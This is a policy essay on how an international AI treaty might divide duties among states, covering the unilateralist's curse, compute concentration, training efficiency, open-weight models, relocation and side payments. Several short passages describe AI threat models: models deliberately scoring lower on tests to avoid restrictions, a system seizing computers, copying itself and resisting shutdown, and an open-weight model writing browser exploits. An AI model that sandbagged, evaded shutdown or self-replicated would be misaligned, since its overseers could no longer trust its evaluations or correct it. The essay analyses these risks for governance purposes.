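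Slow social harm is the clearest case of aggregate effort. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a single powerful system causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers a collapse. The disruptions include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic instability and infringements of rights. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which looks minor alone.

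The comparison with carbon dioxide emissions favours differentiated duties, because countries probably differ widely in how much they contribute to the total harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI adoption ranges from over half the population in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 10 per cent in many poorer economies. But carbon dioxide mixes in one atmosphere, whereas much of this harm stays in the country where people use the AI. To that extent it is a national problem, and a global treaty might not need to cover it.

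Not every state needs to contribute to safety research, but Blomquist and colleagues identify a difficulty that does not arise in asteroid defence, which they call the safety-capability paradox. Research that makes AI easier to understand or more reliable may also make it more powerful, so a government may refuse to share it with rivals. They think that developers can share some things with little risk of making rivals' AI more powerful, such as tests, incident response procedures and shutdown mechanisms. Other work, including much of the research on giving AI systems the right goals, is harder to separate from capability. A state with no obligation to contribute to such research could still have difficulty obtaining the results, even though every other state would be safer if that state's developers used them.

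### The unilateralist's curse

A careful, well-meaning developer can still cause harm alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each decides by its own estimate of whether the step would do more good than harm. A step that would do more harm than good still happens if even one agent mistakenly judges it beneficial. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not.

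Suppose there are N agents and each has a probability p of mistaking the harmful step for a good one. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This is the formula for the total risk from several states, with the same p for each. Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the size of the errors. Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and each agent's estimate has a random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent goes ahead if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16 per cent. P, the probability that at least one agent goes ahead, is then 16 per cent for one agent, 29 per cent for two, about 50 per cent for four and 82 per cent for ten.

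Under the same assumptions, exempting a single state from joint decisions would remove almost all the protection they provide, even if that state was no worse a judge than the others and meant no harm. If ten states pooled their estimates and acted on the average, most of the errors would cancel out, and the probability of a mistake would be below 0.1 per cent. If nine pooled their estimates and the tenth decided for itself, the probability would be about 16 per cent.

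A recent case shows the problem and part of a solution. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies intend to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

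Either company could have ended the secrecy for both by publishing. If publication would do harm, and the companies' judgements followed the assumptions above, there was a 29 per cent chance that at least one would have published. Consulting the same government made their two decisions more like a single decision. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, similarly recommends deferring to existing laws and institutions if everyone doing so would lift the curse. But a laboratory in another country has no particular reason to defer to Washington and, in the statement's own words, "American labs are not the only research labs". Two separate discoveries within months suggest that a third is quite possible.

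P is somewhat lower than in the model if the agents share their errors, as is the total risk from several states. Commercial interest raises P, since a company that stands to profit from a release will tend to judge it too favourably.

Sensible agents can also allow for the curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating the curse as something that affects every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues agree that an agent should consider that, if it is the only one in favour of a step, everyone else has judged the step harmful. In one version of their model, the best rule for four agents is to act only if they estimate the step's value to be above 1. If the true value is −1, that rule would cut the chance that at least one of them acts by mistake from about 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. The rule works only if all four follow it, and a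 treaty could not assume that they would.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, goes further and defends acting alone. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Individuals who defied a consensus have often been right, which is a fair objection to a general rule of conformity. The objection is weaker where a mistake would be irreversible and worldwide, because later successes could not make up for it.

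One actor can also block something beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that take effect only when every signatory has ratified them. If an AI treaty required ratification by every state able to cause a catastrophe, none would be bound if even one was too pessimistic about the treaty's value to ratify it.

### Whether one failure would be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest claim for single-actor risk in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, even if the developer is careful.

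Developers train an AI model by adjusting it until it scores well, rather than by writing its goals into it by hand, so it may end up pursuing something they didn't intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

A very capable system would probably benefit from acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, whatever its goal. Kasirzadeh explains the standard example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over computers, becomes more capable as a result, and so can take over more, and nothing pushes back hard enough to stop the cycle. Tests might give no warning, because in some experiments models have scored lower than usual when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.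 People learn from early disasters with most technologies, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect nobody to survive this one.

If they are right, p is close to 1 for anyone who builds such a system, and strict supervision hardly lowers it. The core duty would then have to be a ban on building superintelligence. No state capable of building it could have a lighter duty, not even the richest and most careful.

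The most doubtful step is probably that a system with the wrong goals would defeat everyone else. It would need a large and lasting advantage over human defenders with powerful AI of their own. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for the second group's view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world. They expect organisations to be slow to give AI important work, and to do so only after it has performed reliably where less is at stake, so people will have time to notice problems and keep limits in place. They would put most effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from failures.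 They consider attempts to keep dangerous AI out of everybody's hands brittle, because one leak or one defector can make such attempts fail.

This last point is about feasibility, and Yudkowsky and Soares could accept it without giving up their conclusion. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, prevention has to work everywhere, however difficult that is. The two views differ on whether the world could survive a failure.

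Recent experience partly supports both sides. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported on an August 2026 letter about cyber defence. The letter predicted growing numbers of complicated attacks but argued that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had accumulated for years. It called this opportunity "the defenders' window", which implies that it may close. The attack on Hugging Face caused little wider disruption, but a slow response to a far more capable system could have worse consequences.

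The earlier example of nine careful states and one lax one had a total annual risk of 5.85 per cent, assuming one failure was enough to cause a catastrophe. If defences were good enough for the world to absorb one failure a year, so that only two or more in the same year caused a catastrophe, the annual risk would fall to about 0.05 per cent. The careful states could then compensate for the lax one, because halving their own risks would roughly halve the total. The same reduction made little difference when one failure was enough.

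The calculation again assumes that failures are independent. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI agents built on the same underlying model may fail together. If developers in several countries used the same flawed model, two failures might be almost as likely as one, and being able to absorb the first would help little.

Kasirzadeh raises a different worry, that societies could gradually lose their capacity to absorb failures. In a thought experiment set in 2040, years of manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption have left societies fragile when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts lead to market crashes, unrest and war, though a healthier world might have recovered from the same attack. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that this "accumulative hypothesis" still needs testing with simulations. If it is roughly right, the attack is a single-actor event whose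 consequences depend on society's general resilience, which is an aggregate-effort good.

Kasirzadeh concludes that decisive risks need central control of advanced AI development, as with nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulative risks need a network of separate monitoring bodies. Duties could vary a good deal between countries for accumulative risks, but for decisive risks they could vary only if some states had no developer that could cause the decisive event.

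### What would move a risk from one type to another

Better defences can take a risk out of the single-actor category. Once everyone has replaced the weak cryptography, a laboratory that publishes a method of breaking it will do little harm, except to data that someone has already intercepted and stored. Until then, the danger falls mostly on those who have not replaced it. Rich states that have replaced it could consider the problem solved while it remains serious for poorer ones, and might then lose interest in a strict common duty.

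A reliable way to control advanced AI would change the situation even more, depending on how it affected the speed and price of AI systems. If the safe method were also the cheapest, developers everywhere would adopt it in their own interest, and discovering it would be enough. If it made systems slower or more expensive, some developers would be tempted to leave it out, and safety would still depend on the least careful of them.

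A flaw in an AI system that cannot leave its developer's computers is mostly that developer's problem, but it becomes everyone's problem once the system is capable enough to rent computing power under a false identity, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Tests of those abilities would therefore be better evidence than a model's general scores that a risk has become one a single actor could cause alone, provided that the model was not deliberately doing badly on the tests.

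Such changes can happen faster than governments revise treaties. Less than a year after a major international review described breaking encryption as beyond AI's abilities, two companies found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on every day.

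## Which states could host a dangerous developer

If no developer in a state could cause a catastrophe, that state's p in the formula for total risk is zero, and a treaty can excuse it from the core duty without raising that risk. This is probably true of most states today, because training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and few countries have that many. Whether this justifies a lasting exemption depends on how soon these states could host a dangerous developer, and on whether the exemption would attract developers to them.

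### Where the computing is

Using customs records and production data, the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. All other countries share the rest. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, and a single foundry in Taiwan makes almost all of the chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

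China is second by a long way. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They studied the cooling equipment in satellite images of Horinger to estimate how much power its buildings could use, then worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They arrived at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual yardstick, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much. (Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives Colossus 2 the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, which would put Horinger nearer 5 per cent of it than 7.)

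Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins's *Compute North vs. Compute South* examines which states host AI computing on their territory and could therefore regulate it. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* gives the University of Oxford's count as 33 states, 24 of them with computing suited to training advanced models, while TechRepublic's *Global Divide* reports 32. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries host data centres run by home-grown cloud companies.

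About 160 states host no AI computing that the public can rent. This count could miss private company clusters or military ones, and it will soon be out of date. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from an American security think tank, shows that governments announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024, mostly in the Middle East and East Asia.

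### How much computing is enough

A small share of the world's computing can still train a powerful model. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Horinger is within that range, though it is far smaller than Colossus 2.

Several governments identify the models that need most scrutiny by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. South Korea and China both use a figure near 10²⁶, and a draft bill in the US Congress proposes a similar one, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger campus's peak at 1.6 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. At a fifth of that peak, the whole campus would reach 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. A cluster a tenth of the size,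 equivalent to roughly 8,000 H100s, would take about a year. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, so the smaller cluster might cost $640 million, which many governments and quite a few companies could afford.

American export controls may prevent some of them from buying the chips openly, but chips can also be smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about eighty times what the small cluster would need. The estimate is rough, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

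A training run of 10²⁶ operations is not dangerous in itself. Bengio and colleagues thought that the largest runs had already passed that figure, and the computing used in such runs has been growing about fivefold a year. A run of that size, spread over a year on 8,000 chips, would therefore produce a model well behind the leaders, unless the same amount of computing could by then produce a much more capable model.

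### Cheaper training

It does buy more each year, because developers find better training methods and better data. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall a hundredfold is

t = ln 100 / ln r

If the amount of computing needed falls by two-thirds each year, a state that now has a hundredth of that amount would have enough in about 4.2 years without buying more chips.

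A threefold yearly reduction in the computing needed for a fixed level of performance is close to an older estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, which found that this requirement halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer figure of about sixfold a year. Barnett's range, published in August 2026, runs from threefold to sixtyfold.

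The top of that range comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett, Yudkowsky and Soares all work. For each level of ability, its author found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast the compute required fell. Averaging the levels in different ways gave results from 16-fold to 60-fold a year, and the 60-fold figure relies on subjective weights.

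| Annual fall in the computing needed | Source of the rate | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 2024 study cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 4.7 years |
| Threefold | Low end of Barnett's range | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | *From AGI to ASI* | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | Lower estimate from MIRI | 1.7 years |
| Sixtyfold | High end of Barnett's range | 1.1 years |

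Under the newest published range, the 4.2 years could be as little as 1.1. AI chips have also been giving about 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year. If the computing needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year as well, the chips for it would become a hundred times cheaper in about 2.1 years.

The high estimates measure how fast followers catch up. That is the relevant rate for an exemption, because the worry is that a second or tenth state will soon be able to do what the leader did. But followers may need less computing partly because they can learn from a stronger model that already exists. The same rate would not apply to a developer trying to get ahead of everyone.

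*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to expect slower spread. Many improvements in training methods have helped mainly in very large training runs, so a developer with few chips gains less from them than the usual estimates imply. But *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the least computing needed to score 15 per cent on the MMLU-Pro test fell 50-fold, or 8,000-fold if the count includes small developers. The test is multiple-choice with up to ten options, so 15 per cent is not much better than guessing, and the result is little evidence of how much computing a dangerous model would need.

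All of these rates may also be out of date. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Larger runs may explain some of this, and the data come from one company's models tested on its own code. But if better methods explain much of it, the requirement could now be falling faster than studies of older models suggest. Epoch AI's review of the estimates, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also cautions against trusting the specific numbers. It would be quite risky for a treaty to rely on any one of them to decide how long an exemption could safely last.

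### Downloading, renting and copying

A state can also gain access to dangerous abilities without training a model from scratch, by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones. The longer lag may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to a public test.

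Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 chips or more can run on a few, and the parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody can recall copies already downloaded. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year.

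GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can use published security fixes to develop attacks. Fixes for the Firefox browser are public for a while before users receive them. When Epoch AI's researchers had the model study such fixes, it produced working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities in September, but the protection this offers looks rather temporary. If open-weight models continue to trail the leading models by six to seven months, anyone could download comparable abilities by about the spring of 2027.

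Open-weight models matter for exemptions in two ways. A state with no large data centre or AI industry can still be home to people who misuse a downloaded model, so its p may be above zero for biological and cyber attacks. And a state with one open-weight developer can supply attackers everywhere, so strict rules on closed models elsewhere would delay attackers' access only until that developer caught up. A delay of months is useful for repairing software, but probably too short for developing and manufacturing a vaccine.

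Developers can also rent chips in another country. In April 2026 Epoch AI noted that US export controls generally let Chinese customers use cloud computing outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials probably wrote the rule because companies were already using computing across borders. *The Business Times* reported the same month that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely.

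A count of data centres does not show which states could host a developer, because a company in a state with no chips can train a model in a state with thousands. Perhaps neither government will regard the company as its responsibility. A third government may also be involved if the data centre's operator is foreign. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* found that American companies operate 48 per cent of data centre projects outside the United States, weighted by investment. Washington could regulate those companies even where it has no authority over the territory. That would help to close the gap in responsibility, but it would leave the remaining projects to their host states.

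Finally, a developer can copy some of a stronger model's ability through its outputs, a process called distillation. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. To do this, the developer needs one or more accounts with the provider, but no access to the stronger model's parameters.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an American official who considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Providers can look for suspicious accounts and close them, and a distilled copy will usually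 trail the original. But the copier need not reproduce the original's safeguards, so a leading developer that takes precautions can unintentionally help a less careful one catch up.

### Relocation

A treaty could spread capability if lighter duties in some states encouraged developers to move there, the "regulatory flight" that Blomquist and colleagues warn about. A state that had no developer when it joined might acquire one because it was exempt.

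A company can register abroad, send its model over the internet and keep renting chips where they already are. Its staff are harder to move. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government might notice if several of them emigrated. Barnett also suggests that governments could regularly interview such researchers about their work, but this would fail if the researchers moved to a state that refused to cooperate. It would also fail if AI systems could do the research, since there would then be fewer people to watch.

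Shipping shows how widespread relocation can become when it is easy. The state that registers a ship has the main legal responsibility for enforcing safety rules aboard, and some states register ships for foreign owners who want lower taxes, cheaper crews or lighter regulation. Critics call these registries flags of convenience. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade agency, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity. American companies run the Liberian and Marshallese registries from offices in Virginia.

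The safety record of these registries is mixed. Two Liberian-registered tankers, the Torrey Canyon in 1967 and the Amoco Cadiz in 1978, ran aground and spilled huge amounts of oil on the coasts of Britain and France. In the 1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding, European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones. They now rank registries by the inspection results. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have ranked well for years, while Togo and the Comoros have spent years on the black list.

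A ship registry open to foreign owners can enforce decent standards, particularly when other governments check its ships. But an owner who wants to avoid standards can choose a worse registry, and for a single-actor risk the worst registry matters more than the average. In a 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining, judges expressed a similar worry about "sponsoring States of convenience".

Port inspections work because ships must keep entering other countries' ports to earn money. A government can likewise bar a foreign AI company from selling its products there until it passes an inspection, and a developer that depends on those sales will probably comply. A developer with a rich backer may not need the sales, and an uncontrolled system could do damage before the company had anything to sell. Governments can also restrict the supply of chips, but a developer can use chips for years after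 delivery without having to return them for inspection.

Climate policy is a less alarming comparison. When one country limits emissions, some production moves to countries that do not, an effect called carbon leakage. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, combined 25 studies and found that leakage estimates typically ranged from 5 to 25 per cent of the emissions cut, with a mean of 14 per cent. At the mean, a country that cuts 100 tonnes still lowers world emissions by 86 tonnes.

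Leakage of a single-actor risk could cancel almost the whole benefit of strict supervision. Suppose that supervision would lower the tenth state's annual risk in the earlier example from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the total for all ten states from 5.85 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the risk comes from one company and that company moves to an exempt state, nearly all of the 5 per cent moves with it, even if nine other companies stay and obey the rules.

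It is uncertain how many developers would move, but most would probably stay where they are. They need investors, engineers, electricity and customers, and a small exempt state may have none of these. But the developers with the most to gain from moving would be those most inconvenienced by the safety rules, and these may also be the most dangerous.

### What satellites can see

Supporters of exemptions can reply that large training sites are few, easy to see and slow to build, so governments would have time to act before a new state became dangerous. At Horinger, for example, workers started clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running in June 2025 with the equivalent of 19,000 H100s. The campus reached the equivalent of 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI tracked the work through satellite images, in which coloured streaks showed that some cooling fans were turning.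 It expects the next building under construction to open in early 2028. Gigawatt data centres take about two years to build.

*The geography of AI compute*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that governments can enforce rules on computing within their own territory. A state that wanted to host a leading-scale site would therefore give others roughly two years' warning, and its government could legally supervise the site once it opened.

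This reply is convincing for sites on the scale of Colossus 2, but less so for smaller ones. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls tenfold in the 2.1 years it takes to build a gigawatt site. If it falls sixfold a year, it falls 43-fold in that time. Inspectors watching for another site on that scale might overlook a much smaller building that had come to have enough computing for the same ability. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, the cluster of 8,000 H100-equivalents would need about 17 megawatts, less than half what Horinger's first AI building uses.

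Accounts can conflict even about large sites. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt site filled entirely with Chinese chips and switched part of it on. At Horinger's ratio, a full gigawatt would support nearly 480,000 H100-equivalents. Yet after a broad search of China's main data centre hubs, Cottier and Bye named only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's 81,000. The two accounts may be compatible if most of Z.ai's site was still idle. Otherwise, either the report was exaggerated or experienced observers missed one of the largest AI sites in China.

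Satellite images also cannot show what the chips are doing. A data centre could answer customers' questions during the day and train a model at night, and inspectors enforcing a treaty that restricts only training would have to tell the two apart. They would need access to the site or monitoring equipment on the chips. A state with no duties under the treaty would not have to let them in.

### Exempting a state or setting a threshold

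A treaty can take account of today's concentration of AI development in two ways. It can exempt listed states because of their status, for instance as developing countries or countries without an AI industry. Or it can bind every state to the same core duty, which requires action only when a developer or data centre in its territory passes a capability threshold. At first, the two versions might require almost the same of a small state. But if a developer or data centre there later passed the threshold, only the second version would require the state to act.

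A company with rented chips might move to a state without an AI industry three years after the treaty begins. Under a status exemption, that state has no duty to supervise the company until the parties amend the list, and it may well vote against the change. Under the threshold, the duty applies as soon as the company passes it. If the new host enforces the rule, the company also gains nothing by moving, because it would have faced the same rule at home.

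A treaty's list of states with obligations can become outdated. The Kyoto Protocol gave China no emissions target because it was a developing country, but China became the world's largest emitter within about two years of the protocol taking effect in 2005. This was a serious problem even for an aggregate-effort good, and a similar delay in updating the list for a single-actor risk might be disastrous.

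Thresholds can become outdated too. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would soon miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank whose report the Geneva commentary describes, proposes an international threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, combined with demonstrated abilities and reviewed as methods improve. Because states with a growing AI industry will have reason to delay reviews, the threshold needs either a fixed review timetable or a formula that lowers it automatically.

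Barnett would also slow the erosion by restricting research that makes training more efficient, but this restriction would be difficult to enforce and would rule out much useful work. Developers could also evade a threshold by splitting a training run among several small clusters, each below the limit for inspection. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters to make this harder.

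Measuring ability directly would avoid some of these problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Each company would agree not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but argues that a loss limit has drawbacks that other rules would have to address. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

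Loss is also harder for a treaty to verify, because inspectors can estimate a site's computing power from outside but need the developer's help to measure a model's loss. A treaty could use computing power to decide whom to inspect, then use loss and tests of dangerous abilities to decide what the developer may do next. Open-weight models need tests in any case, because someone with few chips can download a capable model and train it a little further, and a rule that counted only the new training would miss the resulting model.

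A threshold works only if somebody checks whether developers have passed it. Even a state with no AI industry would need to know who owned large clusters in its territory, who was renting them and which companies had registered there, and to report this to others. For most states this would be a modest task at first, but each time the threshold was lowered to keep up with better training methods, it would apply to smaller clusters in more countries, including some with hardly any inspectors.

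## Paying or pressing reluctant states to meet a common duty

A common duty is most burdensome for states with few inspectors, and some governments will see little reason to accept it. Other governments can offer them money, technology, training or access to AI's benefits, or penalize them for refusing. Economists have worked out when payment is enough under the minimum rule, and their results also suggest when it will fail.

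### Why unequal states need payments

Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, examine which agreements hold together when the smallest effort decides the outcome. Each state i chooses an effort qᵢ and receives

Vᵢ = Bᵢ(Q) − Cᵢ(qᵢ), where Q = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ)

Bᵢ is the state's benefit from the common level Q, and Cᵢ is the cost of its own effort. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, while each extra unit of the good adds no more benefit than the last. Every state therefore has a preferred level, at which the cost of one more unit would equal its benefit (Bᵢ′ = Cᵢ′). Without an agreement, the state with the lowest preferred level sets Q for everyone, as in Varian's model.

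Some states can form a coalition and choose the level that maximises their combined payoff. That level lies between the lowest and highest levels the members prefer. Caparrós and Finus call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

- Identical states need no agreement. They all prefer the same level, so a coalition would choose what each would have chosen anyway.
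- If states differ and cannot pay each other, no stable agreement raises the level. To raise it, an agreement has to bind the state with the lowest preferred level, and that state does better outside.
- If states differ and can pay each other, at least one stable agreement raises the level, and it leaves nobody worse off.

The proof of the third result starts with a coalition of the most reluctant state and one keener partner. If several states tie for most reluctant, the coalition needs all of them. Raising the level to what is best for the pair together increases their combined payoff, so the partner can pay the reluctant state more than it loses. If other states then want to join, the coalition grows until none does.

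The first result assumes that states settle on the best level they would all accept. Most of the Texas students in the weakest-link experiments failed to do this. Caparrós and Finus also model a case in which coordination gets worse as the number of separate parties grows. In that case, identical states do gain from an agreement, and the only stable agreement includes them all.

### Three treaties for two states

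Suppose a keen state gets a benefit of 10Q from the common level Q, a reluctant state gets 2Q, and effort q costs each of them q²/2. Left alone, the keen state would choose 10 and the reluctant state 2, so the common level is 2. Their combined payoff at a common level Q is 12Q − Q², which is highest when Q is 6. Moving from 2 to 6 raises the keen state's payoff from 18 to 42, a gain of 24, and lowers the reluctant state's from 2 to −6, a loss of 8. If the keen state pays the reluctant state any amount between 8 and 24 to make this move, both are better off.

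| Arrangement | Common level | Keen state's payoff | Reluctant state's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 2 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Lighter duty: keen state does 6, reluctant state 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Equal duty of 6, no payment | 6 | 42 | −6 | 36 |
| Equal duty of 6, payment of 16 | 6 | 26 | 10 | 36 |

The lighter duty leaves the reluctant state no better off, and the keen state spends 16 on extra effort that protects nobody. An equal duty without payment produces the highest possible total, but the reluctant state would refuse to sign, or sign and then neglect its inspections. The payment of 16 divides the gain from cooperation equally.

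The keen state needs to cover only part of the reluctant state's added costs. Those costs are 16, but the reluctant state also gains 8 in benefits, so a payment of just over 8 would be enough.

If a state is only short of inspectors, paying for more would probably cost little compared with the danger. In the earlier example of nine careful states and one lax one, cutting the tenth state's annual risk from 5 to 0.1 per cent lowered the total risk by almost 4.9 percentage points. If a catastrophe would cost each state $1 trillion, that reduction is worth about $49 billion a year to each of the other nine, far more than a national inspectorate would cost.

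### Who will pay

Payment becomes harder to arrange when several states could afford it. Suppose first that only one state is keen and three are reluctant, with the same benefits and costs as before. The best joint level is 4. If all four states move from 2 to 4, the keen state gains 14 and each reluctant state loses 2. The keen state can easily cover their combined loss of 6, and an agreement among all four is stable.

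With three keen states and one reluctant one, the joint best level is 8, and the total gain from reaching it is 72. But any keen state can leave and let the other two pay. The remaining coalition would then aim for about 7.3, and the state that left loses only about 1.6 from the lower level. The three keen states would therefore give up at most 4.7 in total to keep the full agreement, but the reluctant state needs 18, so an agreement among all four is unstable. In the only stable agreement that raises the level, one keen state pays the reluctant one to reach 6, and the other two pay nothing.

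That agreement still secures 64 of the possible 72. But each keen state would rather one of the others paid, so all three may wait.

The pattern in these examples is fairly general. Caparrós and Finus find that agreements with payments are most likely to be stable when one state cares far more than the rest and the reluctant states all want similar levels, somewhat below the average, but that these conditions also tend to make the gains small. In the examples, the stable agreement among all four states was worth 8, while the unstable one would have been worth 72.

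An AI treaty may have several payers, including the United States, China and the richer European countries. Their payments add up, so the fund they pay into is an aggregate-effort good, even when the care it pays for is a weakest-link good. The payers could therefore owe very different amounts. Fixing their shares in the treaty would help, because otherwise each has a reason to pay less and rely on the others.

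### Money or help in kind

Donors can give a reluctant state money to spend on inspection, or they can send inspectors. Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, compared money with help in kind in a model where states first decide how much money to transfer and then how much to contribute to the good in either country. According to the summary in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007), money can leave both countries better off than help in kind if the two are equally efficient at producing the good. The case for money is stronger if the recipient can do the work more cheaply.

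For AI, by contrast, donors may well spend less by sending their own staff than by paying for local work. In the earlier example, a unit of inspection cost 1 in a state with plenty of trained staff and 4 in a state with few. Ten units in the second state would cost donors 40 if they paid for local work, but 10 plus travel if they sent their own people.

Help in kind also largely turns a weakest-link good into one that depends on total effort, which is why Caparrós and Finus left it out of their model. If the keen islander can build on a neighbour's stretch of the dike, efforts at the lowest point add up, whoever supplies them. Every state's territory still needs the same protection, but its government need not provide all of it.

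Lei and colleagues tested aid in money and aid in kind on 140 students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Each pair, one rich player and one poor, shared 10 units of experimental money in each of 30 rounds. Players could first give some of their money away, then divided what they had between private consumption and their own contribution to a weakest-link good. The researchers chose the numbers so that, in theory, the two kinds of aid would work equally well.

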